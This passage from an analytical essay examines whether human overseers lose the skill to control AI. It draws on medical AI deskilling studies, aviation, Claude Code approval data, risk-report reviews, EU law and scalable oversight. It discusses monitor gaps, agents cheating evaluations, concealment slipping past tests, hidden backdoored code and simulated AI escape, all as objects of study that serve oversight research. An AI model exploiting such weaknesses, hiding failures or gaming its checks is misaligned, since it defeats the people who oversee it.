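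Workload is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. But those figures count only diagnostic examinations. The doctors presumably did fewer screening examinations once the programme stopped, so their total workload may have risen much less. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a study of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, also found that doctors working without AI did about as well late in their daily schedule as early in it. This is evidence against tiredness within a day, but not against exhaustion that builds up over months.

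Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. It seems more likely that they were looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

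In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole intestinal lining or judging which growths matter. That might not harm patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although these growths were too rare for the study to rule out a loss. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

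### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

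| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' small decline could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a moderate loss, from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors kept learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

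When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Lapsed attention would explain a temporary effect better than lost skill would. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

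Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. They tracked 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had high detection rates before the centre introduced AI kept improving in examinations without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

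A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The rooms without AI may also have received more of the seriously ill patients, since the study didn't randomly assign patients to rooms.

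The Polish result is a warning worth following up, but the effect is not established, since one study showed a decline and two showed none. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm the phenomenon and that no remedy has been established yet.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have used autopilots for decades, and flight simulators can test how well they fly without them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots were still reasonably good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*).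 Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and keep updating a mental picture of the situation, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

This is worrying for AI oversight, because reviewing an agent's work is much more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than holding its control column steady. Casner and colleagues also thought that how well pilots keep these thinking skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. If so, a reviewer who questions an agent's work may lose less skill than one who waits for an alarm.

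Other studies are less positive about hand-flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots are at particular risk of losing the skill because they fly only a few times a month, and Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend giving them extra training or switching them to short-haul routes more often.

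None of these studies followed the same pilots as they became more reliant on automation. Pilots who had flown more by hand recently may have differed in other ways, and the studies used tests too different to show whether pilots in 2016 were worse than pilots in 2010. The studies therefore support the claim that skills weaken without practice, but can't show whether the decline continues from one generation of pilots to the next.

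*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recounts that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors in 2013 and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in both training and regular flights. In 2016, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand, and that it could not easily find out how often they flew manually.

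An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule covers only takeoffs and landings, so a pilot could meet it and still be out of practice at tracking the aircraft's position without a map.

Airlines' own safety systems can also discourage practice. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the software monitoring their flights will flag a deviation. Most participants also thought that simulator training alone was not enough. An employer that wanted engineers to write some code by hand could discourage them in the same way if it judged them on errors or speed.

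### Safer flights with less practised pilots

*Reliance on autopilot is now the biggest threat to flight safety* (Newton, 2013) describes a study for the FAA that found automation had made airline travel much safer overall, even though pilots' reliance on it had become the biggest threat to flight safety. This suggests that pilots' loss of practice has not been disastrous.

Automation can make pilots worse at handling dangerous situations and still reduce accidents. Suppose that, before automation, pilots faced 100 dangerous situations in every million flights and mishandled 5% of them, causing five accidents. Automation then prevents 90 of those situations, but pilots have less practice and mishandle 20% of the remaining ten, causing two accidents. Pilots are now four times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation, but accidents have fallen by 60%. Accidents would rise only if pilots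 mishandled more than half of the remaining situations.

Improvements in engines, weather forecasting and accident investigation also made flying safer, so automation isn't the only cause. The record is still a strong objection to any version of the erosion argument that assumes less practised people must get worse results. Passengers want to arrive safely and now do so more reliably, which in Chin and colleagues' terms is more control over the outcome, even though pilots are less able to take over. But the objection holds only if automation prevents far more trouble than it creates, and regulators have to establish that separately for each new kind of machine.

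In medicine, the best evidence for a similar net benefit comes from the health service for American military veterans. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study that randomized which facilities got AI first. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received it and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at 97 that had not. Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that earlier trials might exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups also used AI on other days and might have become worse without it. Comparing whole facilities largely avoids that problem.

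For a rough comparison, suppose AI raises detection by 5 points when it is on, as in the American study, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in the Polish one. Average detection would then fall only if the AI were off for more than about 45% of examinations. A hospital that rarely lost access to the AI would have higher average detection with it, even if the whole Polish decline were real. It is less certain that patients would be healthier. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the additional growths AI finds are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancer cases or deaths.

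Dominitz and colleagues leave the question of deskilling open. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Dominitz compared the AI to blind-spot indicators in cars, which might leave drivers more accident-prone when the indicators are missing but could also prevent accidents. The health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so any future study of deskilling there will have fewer doctors who have never used them to compare with.

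### Minimum shifts for reactor operators

Nuclear power has stricter practice rules than aviation. To keep an American licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to the regulations that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every year, all licence holders must also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

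The shift requirement is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of full-time work. A full-time operator would meet it in a week and a half, so it mainly affects people who keep a licence while doing another job. A quiet shift counts as much as an eventful one, but Bainbridge argued that quiet shifts do little to prepare operators for a crisis. Practising abnormal events and taking the annual test are therefore probably more important for emergency skills.

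These rules show that a commercial industry can afford to keep people in practice. They maintain the kind of reserve needed in Gan and Gan's model, and they reduce the competitive pressure to cut practice because every American plant has to follow them. But their existence doesn't show how well they work. Measuring that would require comparing operators with different amounts of practice, or testing them on faults they hadn't rehearsed.

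### How far the comparison with AI holds

A polyp detector does one job, and an autopilot does a limited set of jobs. Both behave much the same from month to month, and regulators approve them before use. Reactor operators can rehearse a list of abnormal events because their plant will be largely the same next year. An agent such as Codex does much more varied work, and each new version may make different mistakes. Even if engineers practise diligently, they could be preparing for the failures of a version they no longer use. This strengthens the erosion argument for advanced AI.

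The older machines in these records also differ from advanced AI because they have no goals. A misaligned AI agent might choose to fail when the people overseeing it are out of practice, which an autopilot doesn't do. Serious failures in aviation are also hard to miss, and investigators spend months establishing their causes, whereas a security hole in an agent's code may go unnoticed for years, and nobody can learn from it until it is found.

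Other differences make the erosion argument less worrying for AI. A startled flight crew may have only seconds to act, but an engineer who doubts a change can usually delay it, ask a colleague or restore an earlier version. Losing a skill is less dangerous when people have time to relearn it. This advantage disappears if an AI agent acts quickly in the outside world, for example by trading shares or running a power grid, or if competition makes delays too expensive.

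Aviation's experience also counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which people's skills keep falling until they can't take over. After decades of autopilots, pilots can still land by hand, though some do it badly. But they get regular practice, partly because regulators insist on it. Regulators can bar pilots and reactor operators from work if they don't meet licence requirements, but most people who oversee AI agents need no licence. A regulator who wanted similar rules for software engineers would have to decide who needs to practise and which work counts as practice, then test whether it helps them find an agent's mistakes.

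## How people oversee AI systems in use today

Few organisations are handing cognitive work to AI as quickly as the companies that build it. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need over 22 hours a day to read the same proportion at the same speed.

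"More than 90%" may understate Claude's share of the code. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, a 45-fold rise in output would put that share at about 98%. But code volume doesn't measure who decided what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, comes closer to measuring that. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

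Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so it depends on their threshold for "leading". The rise may also look steeper than the underlying change if many projects crossed that threshold within a few months. An increase is still plausible. The Next Web reports that, in an internal experiment, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next at difficult moments 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

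### When the work is building the next AI system

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included the 26% figure in a list of reasons to doubt the company's caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who regarded that item as ordinary business. Any software company might automate as much of its work as it can, but mistakes in AI development have different consequences from mistakes in other work.

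Automating AI research poses a different risk from automating other work, such as bookkeeping, because errors may end up in the training data, safety tests and monitoring tools that a company uses to build and judge its next system. Suppose Claude writes a test for whether a model conceals its failures, and the test misses one kind of concealment. Even without sabotage, the next model could conceal failures in that way, pass the test, and then help write the test for its successor. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as describing a danger that rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

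Automated research can also produce more tests than people could write, and one test may catch a fault that another misses. Companies can slow down too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. This is evidence that competition has not yet made it impossible to change course, although a company gives up much less by slowing down for a while than by going back to doing the research by hand.

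### What users approve

Anthropic has some of the best data on how people supervise agents, because it can see how customers use its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Until recently, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to the approval fatigue Mitchell and colleagues describe.

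Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They aren't necessarily being careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

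Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and giving them coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little at stake, and engineers protecting their own company's data might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result in a post promoting the checker. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious.

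Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop could reflect fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Combining the testers with the checker would hardly have helped. The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

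Data from real use suggest the same, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who choose manual approval may do different work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People will now get less practice reviewing commands, but they probably weren't learning much from requests they almost always approved.

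Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a string of commands because it comes at a natural pause and describes the work at the level of detail where users know what they want. The rejection rate is the most encouraging figure in the data, since people who stop checking each step can still control the goal. But users may reject some plans only as a matter of taste, and a good plan for a login page would not reveal a security hole in the code Claude later wrote for it.

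### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users might also supervise differently rather than less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn here is the work from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needs no approval for any action | about 20% | over 40% |
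| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder saw less of a change, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but 91 out of 100 turns still ran without one.

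Despite this increase in interruptions, people could be stepping in less often overall. Suppose a new user gets five permission requests in a turn and has a 3% chance of refusing each one, which is the overall refusal rate. If the refusals are independent, she will refuse at least one request in about 14% of turns, before counting any interruptions. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns would step in less often than she does.

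It is also unclear whether the interruptions were useful. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, as a good supervisor would. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and those still using the tool after 750 sessions are presumably people who liked it. The data therefore support the claim that experienced users approve less and interrupt more, but not yet the claim that they intervene better.

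People were also less involved in complex work. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, some kind of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex work has more steps to approve, and its mistakes are likely to be harder to spot.

The agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps if it asks at the right moments, which Anthropic did not establish. It also means that people increasingly rely on the agent to judge when it needs their attention, as the OpenAI team that works with Codex does.

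Most of this work is still short and easy to undo. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only 0.8% of actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible. The longest turns were changing faster. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, before falling back somewhat.

### Delegation outside software

People also delegate work whose results are harder to test than a program. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks.

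Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users might be giving up their own judgement. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements, and one in 6,000 for actions. At the rate for beliefs, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have nearly 7,700 severe cases among them.

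These users tended to ask Claude what they should do, or to have it write a personal message for them, and then accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude had not usually tricked them. This is a loss of control over one's own decisions, and it could happen even to someone who is able to spot factual errors. The same habit of asking and accepting would make a person a poor check on an AI agent. But Sharma and colleagues studied conversations, not supervisors at work, and most users showed no severe signs of this pattern.

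### No repeated tests of the same overseers

To find out whether oversight weakens over the years, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly with planted errors. None of these studies did this. The tester study measured each person once, and the data on experience come from real use, where nobody knows how many errors there were to catch.

A fall in human intervention is very hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI fails. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. Even if both figures describe the same sessions, they don't show whether people intervened more or less often per failure. If success rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two-thirds, so people intervened more often per failure. If it rose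 from 20% to 40%, failures fell by only a quarter, so people intervened less often per failure.

Anthropic has most of what it would need for a better study. It can link sessions to the same Claude Code account over time, and its tester study used a harmless way to plant a dangerous request. It could repeat the test on consenting users every few months and record how much they had worked by hand in between. This would show whether the same people caught fewer of the planted requests over time, though they might do so because they had lost skill or because they had learned to trust the agent.

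Another weakness is that much of the evidence about oversight comes from the systems being overseen. Claude classified the actions in Anthropic's study of autonomy, partly because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data. Anthropic checked some classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true level of human involvement is therefore probably lower than the published figures.

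### What outside reviewers could establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models, as of July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its argument about misalignment starts from the claim that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The report also covers the company's monitoring of internal use and its review of code, and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

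METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

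The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because if people are safe because AI models can't yet do enough damage, they become less safe with each more capable model unless safeguards also improve. Control could therefore get progressively harder even if overseers lost no skill.

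Reviewers have found the risk from automated research harder to judge. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is hard to tell whether they have, partly because the models now do so well on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks that the scores no longer show which models are more capable.

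Outside readers can't easily resolve the disagreement. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. If so, competition also limits how closely the public can oversee AI companies.

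Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that most company safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The August report disclosed that one of Anthropic's automated filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The filter was meant to stop dangerous requests from users, not to supervise agents, but a gap in an agent monitor could go undetected just as easily.

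### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that directly regulate human oversight of AI. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to decide who gets a loan. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

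Training against automation bias has had mixed results, so awareness of it may not help much. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. How much the second check adds depends on how good each person is and whether they make the same mistakes. If each caught only 13.6% of errors, like Anthropic's testers, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%.

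Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. These organisations must also monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

European legislators have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

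Even then, the Act will do little to keep overseers competent. A regulator could reasonably interpret "necessary competence" as a continuing duty, but neither article requires overseers to practise without the system, retake a test, or show how many of its errors they catch. A bank could train its loan officers once, put them in charge of an AI system for ten years, and never find out whether they could still recognise a bad decision. An American reactor operator has to take an operating test every year.

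Articles 14 and 26 will not cover most people who supervise AI agents, because general software development is not on the list of high-risk uses. They would not normally apply, for example, to the OpenAI engineers who direct Codex or the Anthropic researchers who supervise Claude while it helps to build its successor. Separate rules do require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's code of practice for those developers includes loss of control among those risks.

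## Whether people can control work they can no longer do themselves

The most serious objection to the erosion argument is that controlling work has never required matching the skill of the person or machine that does it. Few airline passengers could land a plane, and few patients could perform their own operation, yet both usually get the result they want. If the objection is right, engineers who can no longer write their company's code may still control it, much as a hospital board controls a surgical department.

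Some people who make this objection cite tools such as calculators as a precedent, and others cite the experts whom owners and ministers direct. A third group expects AI to check the work as well as do it.

### Tools that outperform their users

Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic since the 1970s, and nobody has lost power to them. One reason is that their answers are easy to check. Somebody who multiplies 4,817 by 23 can round the numbers to 5,000 and 20, expect roughly 100,000, and notice the mistake if the display reads 11,079 instead of the correct 110,791. Another reason is that a calculator works the same way every day.

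Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products had a similar advantage. People used them for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they could check in seconds. Good experiences with those products may therefore be a poor guide to agents that work for days on something nobody can check quickly.

A tool can also be safe to rely on when its output isn't easy to check. A compiler turns a programmer's code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Programmers trust it because it has behaved the same way for years and because many other users would notice if it didn't. The compiler is a better precedent for AI than the calculator, and it might apply to an AI system that stayed unchanged for ten years. But AI companies often replace their models within months, so those models don't have time to build up such a record.

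### Advisers who know more than their employer

A health minister with no medical training can still run a health service. She can have an auditor examine the accounts, ask a rival expert for a second opinion, and dismiss an adviser who turns out to be wrong. Owners of large companies control their managers in much the same way.

These methods depend on facts about human experts that may not hold for AI systems. An auditor learned her trade separately from the accountants she checks, so she won't make all the same mistakes. Advisers want to keep their reputations and stay out of prison, and they often have to live with the results of their own advice. A rival gains by exposing a bad recommendation. But if the minister consults two copies of one AI model, the second opinion adds very little. And the threat of dismissal only influences a system that cares about keeping its position, which developers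 may not want it to do.

AI Impacts quotes Ajeya Cotra's 2023 analogy for people who train AI systems much smarter than themselves. An eight-year-old with no adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it until he grows up. He can use interviews, work trials and references to find candidates who seem reasonable, but a dishonest candidate can seem reasonable too, so he can't tell when to dismiss a manager, even if he has the right to.

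AI developers have some advantages over the boy. They can test the same model thousands of times, examine its internal activity while it works, and retrain it. The boy would also be much better off with one adult he could trust, even one less clever than the candidates, because she could read the contracts and ask awkward questions. Research on scalable oversight is largely an attempt to give developers similar help, through methods that let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

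### Checkers that make the same mistakes

AI is already better than people at some kinds of checking. The automated checker in Claude Code blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers refused. In February 2026, Anthropic also set a goal of matching the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme at finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early.

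Replacing a poor human checker with a good AI checker is a clear gain, but relying on AI to catch the mistakes of similar AI is riskier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This happened more often between more accurate models. Some of these shared errors may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer when the key is wrong.

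One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. If a company buys its AI monitor from another developer, the monitor may therefore share more of the monitored model's errors than the company expects.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes weaken a majority vote. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. In the Colombian test, the majority of fifteen models was right only 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but someone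 without the answer key couldn't have known which one.

Voting is a crude way to check work. An AI checker that runs a test or looks up a statute has evidence that the original model may have lacked, so it can catch a mistake it would otherwise have made itself. Mistakes that both models would make are most dangerous when the checker judges the work only by reading it.

### Helping a weaker judge

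Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment on assisted judgement in 2022. They let people discuss difficult multiple-choice questions with an unreliable chatbot. The participants answered more accurately with the chatbot's help than either they or the chatbot did alone. This was encouraging, but the chatbot wasn't trying to mislead them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several more elaborate methods that researchers have proposed. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work to help a human evaluator. Judges become more accurate in some settings when they hear from stronger models. But according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones found that this stops working when the gap in ability is too large.

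*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the success of oversight depends on the gap in general ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. The paper measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

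| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success against a system 400 points more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges made better decisions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, but mostly by making attackers better at writing hidden behaviour that worked. More capable attackers were no better at getting that behaviour past the overseer.

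These percentages are rough. The models were playing assigned roles, and people could often have spotted the hidden code easily. The general ratings came from a public website where users vote for the answer they prefer. Both sides would also be much stronger with today's models.

In theory, debate can also fail because a debater might make an argument whose flaw is extremely hard to find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work on when debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

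### Overseeing in small steps

Engels and colleagues also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, so a weak overseer doesn't have to check the strongest system directly.

Suppose the game gives an overseer an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the overseer has to check a system that is 800 points more capable than itself. If it checks the system directly, the two differences cancel out and it has a 50% chance of success. With one intermediate model, each step covers only 400 points, so the overseer at each step keeps a 400-point advantage and has a 91% chance of success. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 83%. Using five steps raises this to 88%, but adding more lowers it because there are more chances to fail.

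If the game gives overseers no advantage over an equally capable opponent, taking smaller steps doesn't help. The overseer would have about a 1% chance of success in one step and slightly less in two. Small steps therefore help only where checking is easier than defeating the check.

A company might also have to repeat the whole process for each new generation of AI. If it had an 88% chance of success each time, it would more likely than not fail at least once in six generations. The chance that people had lost control at some point would keep growing, even if control got no harder from one generation to the next.

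### Safety research with a score

AI could also help oversight keep up by doing some of the research that makes AI systems safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and making claims a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and checked its scores on several benchmarks.

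Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. They also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and they improved the scores of models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with AI safety experience also spent up to eight hours each devising methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human participants couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the top scorer of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. Still, each agent cost roughly $4 an hour and each human participant $150, so a company could afford many more attempts by agents.

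In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Nested oversight needs results like this, in which a weaker system improves a stronger one. But the researchers measured only ten failures.

People still did much of the work that made the agents' results trustworthy. They decided which failures mattered, validated the benchmarks and kept some hidden. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. If people had chosen their measures badly, the agents might have raised scores without making models safer.

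An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. It warns that this might not be true of future models.

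### Research without a score

Some safety research has no clear measure of success. For instance, someone has to judge which proposals are worth pursuing, and a poor choice can waste a lot of time and money.

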